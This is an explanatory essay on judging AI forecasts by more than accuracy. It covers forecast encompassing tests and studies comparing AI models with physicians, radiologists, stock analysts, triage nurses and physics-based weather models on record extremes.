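The garbled copy is like the software fault that added or subtracted two days at random. The physician cannot foresee its errors, but she can correct them once she sees its answer. The formula therefore meets the weaker form of the unpredictability standard, even though its mean squared error is 5 and hers is 2. Even the clerk could improve the formula's estimates. Outcomes in its record average four sevenths of the estimate, so multiplying each estimate by four sevenths would reduce the mean squared error to about 3.7.

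When the formula uses only information about the home, it is just as inaccurate as the garbled copy, so a benchmark would give the two the same score. But the physician can foresee its errors, which are typically about two days, and it is much more useful to her. Adding its answer to her own cuts her error from 2 to 1, whereas the garbled copy gives her no new information.

An expert can also be useful despite scoring poorly on a benchmark. Suppose a records officer knows exactly which copying errors got into the file but nothing else about the patients. On her own, she can do no better than forecast the average stay for every patient. That gives her an error of 6, which is worse than that of every forecaster in the table. But she can cut the garbled formula's error from 5 to 2 by subtracting the copying errors from its answers.

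*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that better benchmark performance is evidence that an AI's answers are more valuable on their own, but when the AI assists a person, the combined value of its answers and the person's information is usually what matters. The framework measures a signal's value by how much it could reduce expected loss if someone used it as well as possible.

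*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applied a measure of this kind in an experiment. The AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the available information value, and people's decisions without the AI contained about 15 per cent. The AI relied more on whether a face flickered, while people relied more on whether someone with dark skin was present. People may therefore have had information that the AI's predictions lacked, but the difference in cues does not prove it, since the 15 per cent could lie entirely within the 65. When people saw the AI's predictions, the information value of their decisions rose only to 30 per cent, so they failed to use much of the information in those predictions.

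### Other ways a less accurate AI can pass

The proof compares the AI with a particular expert, under a particular loss, after she has seen the AI's answer. The garbled copy passed because the physician had not yet seen the answer. Changing the expert, the loss or the test can have a similar effect.

Suppose the formula uses the medical file, the physician knows both the file and the home, and the hospital's accountant knows only the file. The formula's error is 2 and the physician's is 1, but the accountant cannot correct any of the formula's answers. The hospital could truthfully report that its physicians were more accurate than the formula and that its staff could not predict the formula's errors, if it tested physicians for the first claim and the accountant for the second.

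Changing the loss function had the same effect in Gneiting's simulation. Nobody could predict whether the statistician's forecasts would be too high or too low on average, but the pessimist's forecasts had a lower mean absolute error.

A poor forecaster can also pass a weak test. The formula that uses only information about the home is perfectly calibrated, so it passes Mincer and Zarnowitz's regression of outcomes on forecasts, even though the physician beats it by 2 to 5.

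### Forecast encompassing

Economists have long tested whether a second forecast adds useful information to the first. If it doesn't, they say that the first encompasses the second. *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) points out that encompassing is equivalent to "conditional efficiency", an idea from the early 1970s. *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models* (Chong and Hendry, 1986) proposed a test of encompassing for models of whole economies, which were often too large for the usual tests.

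Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann (2019), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall*, define encompassing in a way that works for many kinds of estimate. A forecast f encompasses h if no weighted combination θ₁f + θ₂h has a lower expected loss than f alone. One of these combinations puts all the weight on h, so f must be at least as accurate as h. This is not sufficient for encompassing, as shown by the example of the formula that has the file and the physician who knows about the home.

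Ericsson (1991), in *Parameter Constancy, Mean Square Forecast Errors, and Measuring Forecast Performance*, reached a related conclusion about economic models. A model needs a low mean squared error and coefficients that stay the same over time to forecast well, but it can have both and still forecast badly. Ericsson also examined what information a comparison of squared errors leaves out, and from this he derived a test of whether one forecasting model encompasses another.

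If the combination has to lie somewhere between the two forecasts, the condition for encompassing is simple. Pitarakis (2023), in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, states it in terms of the two forecasters' errors, and it is equivalent to

E[(Y − f)(h − f)] = 0.

The average is positive if the truth tends to lie on the expert's side of the AI's answer. For the five hip patients it is 2. Dividing 2 by the average squared disagreement, 7.4, gives 0.27, so moving the formula's estimates about a quarter of the way towards the physician's for every patient would have cut its mean squared error from 3.8 to about 3.3. Raising only the last patient's estimate from six to nine cut the error to 0.8, because the physician's judgment was much more useful for that patient than for the others.

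Encompassing is therefore weaker than f = m, which rules out every correction, not just weighted sums. Suppose very thin and very heavy patients both stay longer than the formula estimates, and the rival forecast simply rises with weight. The best weighted sum may leave out the rival forecast, even though anyone who looked at the lightest and heaviest patients would see the formula's error.

The result can also depend on the test. In one common test, researchers regress the outcome on both forecasts and check whether the rival's coefficient is zero. In Chong and Hendry's test, they regress the AI's residual on the rival forecast. Clements and Harvey show that the two tests can give different results. This matters when an AI is overcautious. Suppose the formula has the file and the home circumstances but reports only half the deviation they imply, f = (A + B)/2, while the physician uses the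 file, h = A. In the regression on both forecasts, f gets a coefficient of 2 and h gets 0, so the physician appears to have nothing to add, even though her error is 2 and the formula's is 2.25. In Chong and Hendry's test, her coefficient is 0.5, which correctly indicates that she can predict the formula's error.

The regression on both forecasts lets the AI's coefficient take any value, so it doesn't penalize the AI for miscalibration and tests only what the expert could add once miscalibration is corrected. Clements and Harvey found that the tests agreed when each forecast made the best use of its own information, but could disagree when it did not. Human forecasts may well not make the best use of their information.

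The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* shows the same thing in a teaching example with artificial data. Over 112 quarters, one forecast has a mean squared error of 0.17 and the other has 8.81. When both are in the regression, the worse forecast's coefficient is 0.01, indistinguishable from zero, so the better forecast encompasses it. But the better forecast's coefficient is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.03, clearly below 1. Its high forecasts therefore tend to be too high and its low ones too low, and the worse forecast doesn't help correct these errors.

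With real data, a test of accuracy and a test of encompassing can give different results. *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models* (Clark and McCracken, 1999) compares forecasts of American inflation made with and without the unemployment rate. None of the accuracy tests detected a benefit from including unemployment, but all of the encompassing tests did. This may be partly due to sensitivity, since in the paper's simulations a new encompassing test was the best at detecting a real contribution in small samples. So a study that finds experts no more accurate than an AI has not shown that they have nothing to add to the AI's predictions.

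### From capability to efficiency

The comment on Arbital concludes that an AI could become so capable that it would necessarily meet the unpredictability standard, because a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows of and predicts its own residuals better than humans do.

The argument is valid, but its premise about predicting residuals contains almost the whole conclusion. Once the AI has corrected every bias it can detect, its best prediction of its own remaining residual is zero in every case. The premise that no human predicts that residual better therefore means that no human prediction of it beats zero, which, under squared error, is the unpredictability standard.

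Greater accuracy about the world does not establish that premise. The formula with the medical file predicts stays better than the physician who knows about the home, with a mean squared error of 2 against her 5. But she predicts the formula's residuals better than it does. The formula always predicts a residual of zero, with a mean squared error of 2, while she predicts B, with a mean squared error of 1. According to the comment, superintelligences are better at predicting residuals by definition. If so, an AI's accuracy record alone cannot show whether it is a superintelligence.

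A non-circular version of the argument has to start from how the AI produces its answers. Let I be all the AI's inputs. If the AI reports f = E[Y | I], its residuals average zero in every group of cases with the same inputs. If those inputs also include everything the expert knows, each group of cases that look alike to her is made up of these smaller groups, so the residuals average zero there too. Seeing the AI's answer does not help her predict its error, because the inputs determine the answer. The AI then meets even the stricter standard, but only because it has all her information, calculates the expectation correctly and reports the result.

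Private information breaks the first of these conditions, as it did for the hospital's formula. Better reasoning can bring f closer to E[Y | I], but E[Y | I] changes only when the inputs change. A smarter AI that had only the medical file could at most widen its margin of error to allow for what happens at home.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a capable AI would not be limited to the inputs it is given. It might infer trouble at home from the wording of a referral letter, or ask the physician. This is a good reply if the AI can investigate and people answer truthfully. But it makes efficiency depend on access to information as well as intelligence, and an AI that receives only the physician's estimate can still miss things she did not express in it.

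An AI with limited computation can make a predictable error even when its inputs determine the answer. For example, an AI might be given the product of two secret prime numbers, each several hundred digits long, and asked for the last digit of the smaller prime. The product determines that digit, but no published method would let an ordinary computer find the primes in a reasonable time. The AI's best practical estimate is 5, the average of the possible digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. The person who multiplied the primes may know that the digit is 9, and could then predict that the AI's estimate will be 4 too low.

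A much simpler limitation has the same effect. A formula that only adds weighted inputs will miss the long stays of both very thin and very heavy patients, even if it has every patient's weight. Arbital acknowledges that the agent must always be able to learn a model at least as accurate as any that a human or a human institution uses. Another commenter there says that being efficient relative to someone roughly means being smarter than that person in every way, whereas most discussion of advanced AI concerns systems that are smarter in some ways.

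The training target matters because it may give an AI no incentive to correct a bias, even one it can detect. Suppose engineers train a system to reproduce physicians' estimates of hospital stays, and those estimates are on average a day too low. The system's estimates will also be a day too low, and raising them to match the real stays would worsen its training score. Or suppose one patient in ten needs a second operation costing £10,000 and nobody can tell which. An AI trained to minimise absolute error would estimate a cost of zero for every patient, although anyone who knows the figures can tell that this is £1,000 too low on average.

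Arbital describes a similar case in companies. A company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive, even though many traders had known for years that keeping him was a mistake. The mistake persisted because they could not make money by correcting it.

Errors from the training target can be the easiest to correct. If the system's estimate is a day too low for every patient, the clerk can find this in the records and add a day. But if the physicians it copied gave low estimates only for patients who live alone, the clerk needs to know who lives alone, and he may not be able to work that out from the system's estimates.

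## Experts who lose on average but still know something the algorithm does not

Researchers can test on real cases whether experts know something that an algorithm's inputs leave out, such as who is living alone. Alur, Laine and colleagues did so in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) with 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. An emergency physician had to decide whether to admit each patient. Finding the source of the bleeding takes an invasive and expensive endoscopy or colonoscopy, so guidelines recommend first estimating the risk with the Glasgow-Blatchford score.

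The score has nine inputs: blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease, black stools (a sign of bleeding) or a recent faint. These are converted to points and added up, for a total between 0 and 23. According to the guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score leaves out blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A physician may learn about them only by talking to the patient.

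### Physicians against the score

Alur and colleagues treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome. An adverse outcome meant urgent treatment in hospital to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. About 42 per cent of the patients had one. The table compares the physicians with rules that admit everyone above a certain score. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted, and specificity is the share of those without one who were sent home.

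| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule admits patients who score above 7, but it sends home about a quarter of those who needed care. For every hundred patients, it misses 11 and makes about 9 needless admissions, while the physicians miss fewer than one and make about 44 needless admissions. Accuracy counts both errors equally, but if missing a patient is more than about three times as bad as a needless admission, the physicians did better than the rule.

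The rules with thresholds of 1 and 2 are harder for the physicians to argue against, because they were also more accurate than the physicians and missed only slightly more patients.

### The swap test

Physicians could have low accuracy because they are cautious, yet still know a good deal about individual patients. Alur and colleagues looked for this knowledge by comparing patients whom the score does not distinguish.

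First they paired patients who had the same values for all nine inputs. Suppose in one pair the physicians admitted the first patient and sent the second home, and only the first had an adverse outcome. Both decisions were right, so swapping them would make both wrong. In another pair, the physicians may have sent home the patient who came back bleeding and admitted the one who was fine, so swapping the decisions would make both right. In all other pairs, the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so a swap leaves the number of errors unchanged.

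Next, a computer tossed a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the decisions, then counted the errors, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the physicians knew nothing useful beyond the nine inputs, which patient in a pair they admitted was a matter of chance, and their real decisions should look like one more random shuffle. If they did know something useful, their real decisions should contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles with fewer errors than the real decisions, with ties broken at random.

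| Pairs | Pairs where a swap changes the errors | Swap adds errors | Swap removes errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, and in 42 of those the physicians had admitted the right patient. Choosing by coin flip would produce a result this strong about once in 18 billion tries. The reported p-value is much larger because 1,000 shuffles cannot produce one below 1/1,001. In the first four rows, both patients in every pair had the same inputs. The last row is slightly weaker evidence because 265 of its pairs had different inputs, and the physicians could have used those differences without any private information.

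The physicians' caution cannot explain this result. A swap doesn't change the number of admissions, so it either adds one missed patient and one needless admission or removes one of each. The counts in the table therefore don't depend on how much worse one error is than the other.

The result applies to any algorithm that uses only these nine inputs, even the best possible one. Such an algorithm has to give both patients in a pair the same probability. If the patients whom physicians admit do worse on average than matching patients whom they send home, that probability must be wrong on average for at least one of the two groups, so the algorithm fails the unpredictability standard relative to the physicians.

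### How much the physicians knew

In this test, an effect of admission could look like physicians' knowledge. A patient in a hospital bed may receive urgent treatment partly because a specialist is on hand, while a similar patient at home recovers without it. Admission would then make an adverse outcome more likely to be recorded, even if the physicians had chosen whom to admit at random. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for decisions that affect outcomes. Two facts they point out reduce the problem but do not remove it. A different doctor, usually a gastroenterologist, decides on the treatment, and the study counted readmissions among the patients sent home.

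The physicians' extra knowledge may also have been ordinary. The score sorts haemoglobin into a few bands, while a physician can see the actual figure. If that was their advantage, a better algorithm could use the same information. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other definitions of the inputs, but the test shows only that the physicians knew something beyond the inputs the researchers chose.

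Evidence that experts know something the algorithm misses doesn't show how useful that knowledge is. In later work on the same patients, Alur and colleagues sorted them into seven groups within which no small decision tree could predict the outcome much better than the group's average. They then tried to improve on those averages using the physicians' decisions. On 724 held-out patients, the mean squared error fell from 0.1442 to 0.1362, but the improvement was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that the physicians said yes to 86 per cent of patients, so knowing that they said yes to a patient added little information. Asking the physicians for probabilities might have revealed more.

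The physicians' additional knowledge seems to have been concentrated in certain patients. One rule in the same paper left decisions to the physicians for one group of patients and made the same decision for everyone within each of the other six groups. It automated 86 per cent of decisions and admitted 53.6 per cent of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77.0 per cent for the physicians. However, its sensitivity was 97.4 per cent, below the guideline minimum of 99 per cent.

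### X-rays that eight models could not tell apart

The swap test needs patients with equal inputs, and no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, get round this by asking which patients look alike to a chosen class of models. They call a group S of patients algorithmically indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

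where X is the model's input, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. The covariance is zero if there is no straight-line relation between two quantities. The models may all know that patients in the group are at high risk, but within the group their answers say almost nothing more about who is ill.

Suppose an expert's forecast h varies with the outcome Y inside such a group. Fitting a straight line from h to Y lowers the mean squared error by Cov(Y, h)² / Var(h), compared with predicting the group's average. This reduction is at least 4 · Cov(Y, h)², because the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most ¼. No model in the class can lower the error by more than 2α, so the line fitted to the expert's forecast predicts better than all of them whenever its reduction is larger than 2α.

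They applied this to eight leading models from a public competition to read chest X-rays. The test set had 500 X-rays. The majority opinion of five radiologists served as the truth, and three other radiologists competed against the models. The radiologists and the models did about equally well overall in diagnosing atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight models diagnosed atelectasis in 148 of the patients (29.6 per cent). Because the models gave the same answer for every patient in this group, their answers could not correlate with the truth there, but the radiologists' answers did.

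The published rates imply the following counts.

| | Collapsed lungs found (of 106) | Healthy patients cleared (of 42) | Correct answers (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Handing these patients over to a radiologist would have added at most one correct answer, and using the second radiologist would have meant nine fewer. But the radiologists' judgments did provide information about the probabilities. Among all 148 patients, 72 per cent had a collapsed lung. The share was 79 per cent when the first radiologist agreed with the models and 49 per cent when she disagreed. Using those two figures in place of 72 per cent would lower the Brier score for the group from 0.203 to 0.187. Her disagreement is therefore a good reason to look at a patient again rather than overrule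 the models.

The radiologists in this study saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information of the kind that comes from a telephone call. They saw something in the image that the models had missed or not used. This is a weaker finding than the one about bleeding patients, because a better model could learn to see it too. Researchers had evaluated these eight models by 2021, and current models may well distinguish between patients whom those eight treated alike. The radiologists could also appear more skilled than they were for two other reasons. The models may have been more confident about some of the 148 patients than others, but their yes-or-no answers don't show this. And because other radiologists determined the correct answers, some of the agreement may come from shared habits of reading X-rays.

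Results were similar for two of the other four conditions, with at least two radiologists doing better than the algorithm on a sizeable minority of patients. The remaining two conditions had too few cases to tell.

Non-experts can also be less accurate than an algorithm on average and still have information it lacks. In another experiment in the same paper, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. An algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2 per cent of the time, and the best set of guessers was right 67.3 per cent of the time. Yet among photographs that the algorithm scored alike, people's guesses still predicted who had succeeded, even when the guessers had seen no examples beforehand. They could see the whole photograph, most of which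 the 33 features did not capture.

### Stock analysts

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, found a similar pattern among stock analysts. They collected 948,054 forecasts of share prices twelve months ahead, covering 6,190 firms. They then trained a model on company disclosures and on industry and economic data from just before each forecast, but withheld the analysts' forecasts. They kept improving the model until it beat the analysts as a whole, so that result was partly a product of the study's design.

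In this draft, the model came closer to the actual price than the analyst in 55.9 per cent of cases. When the researchers added the analysts' forecasts to its inputs, the combined model beat the original model in 55.8 per cent of cases. In the journal version, the AI beat the analysts in 54.5 per cent of cases, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), and the combined model beat the AI in 54.8 per cent, according to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect. The AI's forecasts therefore did not encompass the analysts' forecasts, which still added useful information.

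These figures measure how often each forecaster was closer, so they don't quite test the accuracy standard. A forecaster can be closer most of the time and still have the larger average loss if its misses are big enough. Maryland Smith Research reports that the combination avoided about 90 per cent of the analysts' extreme errors and 40 per cent of the AI's.

Cao and colleagues found that analysts working alone did relatively badly when a firm had published a large volume of information, but their contribution to the combined model did not shrink as the volume grew. Analysts at small brokerages were less likely to beat the AI than analysts at large ones, yet they contributed about as much to the combined model. Someone who chose which analysts to keep by their accuracy would have dropped people whose forecasts were just as useful in the combined model.

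The analysts lost partly because of bias that a statistician could remove using their past record. In the draft, removing it raised their share of wins from 44.2 to 48.2 per cent, which closed 69 per cent of the gap to 50 per cent. In the published version, the share rose only from 45.5 to 46.5 per cent, which closed about 22 per cent of the gap. The evidence that analysts add something held up much better between the two versions than this explanation of why they lose.

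It is also unclear which circumstances favour the experts. Ye (2025), in *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?*, compared analysts' forecasts with machine-learning forecasts in 47 stock markets and found that humans did relatively better where data were richer and easier to get. Cao and colleagues, however, found that more public information about a firm favoured the machine. Both could be true, since the quality of a country's data is different from the number of documents about a firm, but it is too simple to say that humans win where data are scarce.

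### Newer medical models

A points table with nine inputs is a weak model to test experts against, and a much larger recent test went against the experts. For *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (2025), Nover, Bai and colleagues asked triage nurses in six emergency departments to predict which patients the hospital would admit, and compared their predictions with those of a model that combined decision trees with a language model for clinical text. According to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), the model was trained on 1.8 million past visits, and on 46,912 new ones it was right 85.4 per cent of the time, against 81.6 per cent for the nurses. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not significantly raise accuracy, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict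 Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*.

The sample was large enough for a sensitive test to detect even a slight contribution from the nurses, but accuracy is not a very sensitive measure. If a nurse's opinion should move the chance of admission from 20 to 40 per cent, the best yes-or-no answer is still no, and the accuracy figure stays the same. Admission is also an unusual event to predict, because hospital staff decide it. A model with 1.8 million examples may have learned the staff's habits better than any one nurse could, but that is little evidence about whether the model or the nurse knows more about the patient's illness.

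A model may already have the clinicians' opinion among its inputs. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose a physician is worried about a patient and orders an extra blood test. The order goes into the record, and the model learns that patients with such orders tend to get worse. The order can make the model more accurate than it would be with its other inputs alone, even though the model's output adds no information for someone who already has those other inputs and the physician's own assessment.

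Such a model could beat physicians on average, and they might find nothing to correct in its answers, because the test orders it used as input already reflected their worry. But if physicians began to wait for the model's warning before ordering the test, the model would lose the input that its warning depended on.

Other recent work offers less direct evidence. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) includes a study of 12 radiologists classifying 120 knee lesions and another of 21 medical professionals reading 20 electrocardiograms. The researchers simulated the AI in both studies. This is a reasonable way to study how clinicians respond to advice, but it cannot show what a real model misses. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains language models to find useful signals that an existing recommendation has left out. Its researchers checked whether the medical signals made sense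 by interviewing one cardiologist and one internist, too few to establish much.

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports that working together improved both the radiologists and the AI agent. When the radiologists worked without the AI, their accuracy rose by about five percentage points with each extra point of stated confidence, while years of experience made no significant difference. So they had some idea which of their answers were right, which would help others decide when to rely on them. None of these studies settles whether physicians hold information that the strongest current models lack.

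### What it takes to prove each claim

A benchmark can estimate how much more accurate an AI is, to within a margin of error. In the table of admission rules, the margins are about two percentage points, and including more patients would shrink them. The estimate could mislead if future patients differ, but it is enough to show how much more accurate the AI is on the stated cases.

Researchers can show that an algorithm fails the unpredictability standard, but they can never show that it meets the standard for all experts. Data from forty-four pairs of patients showed that every algorithm limited to the nine inputs fails. But even if 46,000 nurses' predictions add nothing to a model, the next nurse may have learned something useful from a telephone call that none of the others took.

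Researchers can also refute the standard by mistake if they test enough signals. The bleeding patients in the later study fell into 669 groups, with the same inputs for every patient in a group. If the physicians had known nothing extra, testing each group at the usual 5 per cent level would have produced about 33 false discoveries. Alur and colleagues therefore also applied a much stricter level, 0.05/669. Most groups are far too small for a test at that level to detect anything.

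Small studies have the opposite problem. Suppose a physician says before each outcome how much too low or too high she thinks the AI's estimate is, and her opinion has a true correlation of 0.1 with the residual. If there were no correlation at all, the measured one would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n in a study of n cases. Researchers usually accept a correlation as real if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which happens by chance one time in twenty. For the true correlation to pass that line in 80 per cent of studies, it has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations out, or 2.8 in all. This gives

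0.1 = 2.8/√n, so n = 28² = 784.

Detecting a correlation of 0.1 therefore takes about 780 cases. A study with 200 would miss it about seven times in ten. Detecting a correlation half as large, 0.05, takes four times as many cases, or about 3,100.

Broken-leg cases can matter a lot for individual patients and still produce a correlation of only 0.1, which would lower the mean squared error by just 1 per cent if corrected for. Suppose a formula's residuals have a standard deviation of four days, and one patient in a hundred has a problem at home that only the physician knows about. If the formula's prediction is about four days too low for those patients, the correlation between her knowledge and the residual is 0.1. Her knowledge would correct the prediction by about four days for each of them. A study of 780 patients would include about eight such cases, and a benchmark with a hundred patients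 would probably include just one.

A null result from a large study is still informative. If the measured correlation is zero in 780 cases, researchers can rule out a true correlation beyond about 0.07 in either direction for that expert's opinions on similar patients. To do this, they have to record the expert's view of the AI's error in every case before anyone knows the outcome.

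## Forecasts of weather and world events

Weather forecasters commit to a forecast before the outcome, learn the result within days, and keep archives of millions of forecasts. Researchers have used these archives to test the claim that AI weather models err in a particular direction, by making forecasts that are too mild when the weather breaks records. If the claim held in a form forecasters could use, they would know to add a degree or two whenever an AI model predicted exceptional heat.

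### How learned weather models work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations of atmospheric motion step by step to predict how the wind, temperature and moisture in each cell will change. A learned model is a neural network trained on past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. Training adjusts the network so that its output for a given state of the atmosphere is closer to the state that followed.

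A learned model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based one needs a supercomputer (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*). Most learned models still depend on a physics-based system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, which is the starting point for every forecast.

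Some models forecast a single value for each place and time. Others produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts whose spread shows the uncertainty. Learned models beat physics-based ones on many average scores for both kinds of forecast. For example, three-day temperature forecasts for 2022 from Google DeepMind's ensemble model WeatherNext 2 scored 25 per cent better than those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold.

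### Too mild on record days

The claim about records comes from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, which appeared in a journal in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every place on a fine grid and every calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records. The weather in 2020 broke the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991 times and the wind records 53,345 times, counting each place and time separately.

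Zhang and colleagues tested three learned models that give single values, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all land cases, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three predicted wind better. On the record-breaking cases, HRES was more accurate in almost every comparison. The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. The researchers concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if something capped their forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data.

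These results come from cases selected by the weather that occurred, so the forecaster's dilemma applies again. A perfect forecast would show the same pattern. In the earlier example, where the predictable part of the outcome has variance 4 and the rest has variance 1, the perfect forecast falls short by an average of one fifth of the outcome, so its shortfall grows linearly with no cap.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Beyond the record*. Suppose a forecaster predicts μ, the average outcome given everything she knows. If we keep only the cases in which the outcome exceeds some threshold, we drop the lowest outcomes, so the rest average more than μ and her forecast is too low on average. Raising the threshold drops the lowest of the remaining outcomes, so the shortfall never shrinks. The proof holds the forecaster's information fixed, but a real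 chart mixes many weather situations, so its curve need not rise steadily.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the learned models forecast too few record-breaking events. A perfect forecast of the mean would also forecast too few, because such forecasts vary less than outcomes. In the example, about 127 outcomes in 10,000 exceed 5, but only about 62 forecasts do.

### Heat and cold

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, measured how fast the shortfall grows as temperatures become more extreme. They ran ten AI models on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, the 2023 European heatwave, the 2021 Texas freeze and the December 2022 North American winter storm. They kept the places where the observed temperature was at least two standard deviations beyond normal and fitted a line relating the forecast error to how extreme the temperature was. Five days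 ahead, the shortfall grew by at most about 0.28 standard deviations for each further standard deviation of heat, and by between 0.34 and 0.56 for each further standard deviation of cold.

This selection also uses the observed extreme. In the example with variances 4 and 1, a perfect forecast has a slope of 0.2, which equals the share of the variance that nobody can predict. A slope of 0.5 for a cold outbreak could therefore mean that the models were poor or that the outbreak was hard to foresee five days ahead. Garg and colleagues suggest that ERA5 contains too few examples of the mechanisms behind cold outbreaks. That may be right, but they included no physics-based model, so we can't tell from their slopes whether learning from past data was the cause.

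AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, had a slope of almost zero for the Pacific Northwest heatwave and about 0.44 for both cold events. A slope of zero is not ideal, because a forecast that is right on average at every outcome but still misses in individual cases must vary more than the outcomes do. Its high forecasts are then too high on average and its low ones too low. For a single heatwave, though, a slope near zero may mean only that the forecast was good.

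### Two versions of the truth

Zhang and colleagues avoided the forecaster's dilemma with an additional check on cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases. This is better evidence that HRES was more accurate at the extremes. But the check measured only the size of the errors, not their direction, so it does not show that anyone could have known GraphCast's forecasts were too mild.

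The result also depends on which dataset researchers score the forecasts against. Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so they use a reconstruction. GraphCast's training data came from one such reconstruction, ERA5. HRES starts from another, ECMWF's operational analysis, which is made with a newer and finer version of the centre's model. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives root mean square errors in degrees for temperature forecasts two days ahead.

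| Cases | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against ECMWF's analysis | GraphCast, against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All land cases | 1.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| Heat records observed in ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Both models forecast a heat record | 1.31 | 1.07 | 0.90 | 1.09 |

Each model wins on its own dataset in every row, including the last, where the selection does not depend on the outcome. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored each model against its own dataset, which is common practice. For the observed heat records in the table, this method gives 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast.

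The advantage a model has when scored against its own dataset does not explain everything Van Velthoven and colleagues found. HRES also beat a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on ECMWF's analysis. The results for wind also differed from those for temperature. On observed wind records, HRES had the smaller errors whichever dataset they used, although the learned models did better against ERA5 when both they and HRES had forecast a record.

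### Forecasts that give probabilities

A model that reports the mean may forecast 38 degrees when there is a one in ten chance of 41. This is not an error if the user asked for the mean. To find out whether a model underestimates the chance of extremes, researchers need to score its probabilities on every case, as two papers from October 2026 do.

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on land temperatures in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. They took the existing records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, so the thresholds were fixed before the forecasts began, and they also scored days when no record was broken. In predicting whether a heat record would be broken three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24 per cent better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 21 per cent better.

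In this test, the physics-based ensemble erred in a known direction. Heat records occurred 1.48 times as often as its probabilities implied, against 0.97 times for WeatherNext 2. Wessel and colleagues fitted a standard statistical correction, which requires no knowledge of meteorology, to the ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Applying it to 2022 improved the Brier score for records by 14 per cent. Because the correction came from earlier years, this improvement is evidence that the error was correctable. However, the correction overshot, and records occurred only 0.72 times as often as the corrected probabilities implied. Both AI models still scored better than the corrected ensemble.

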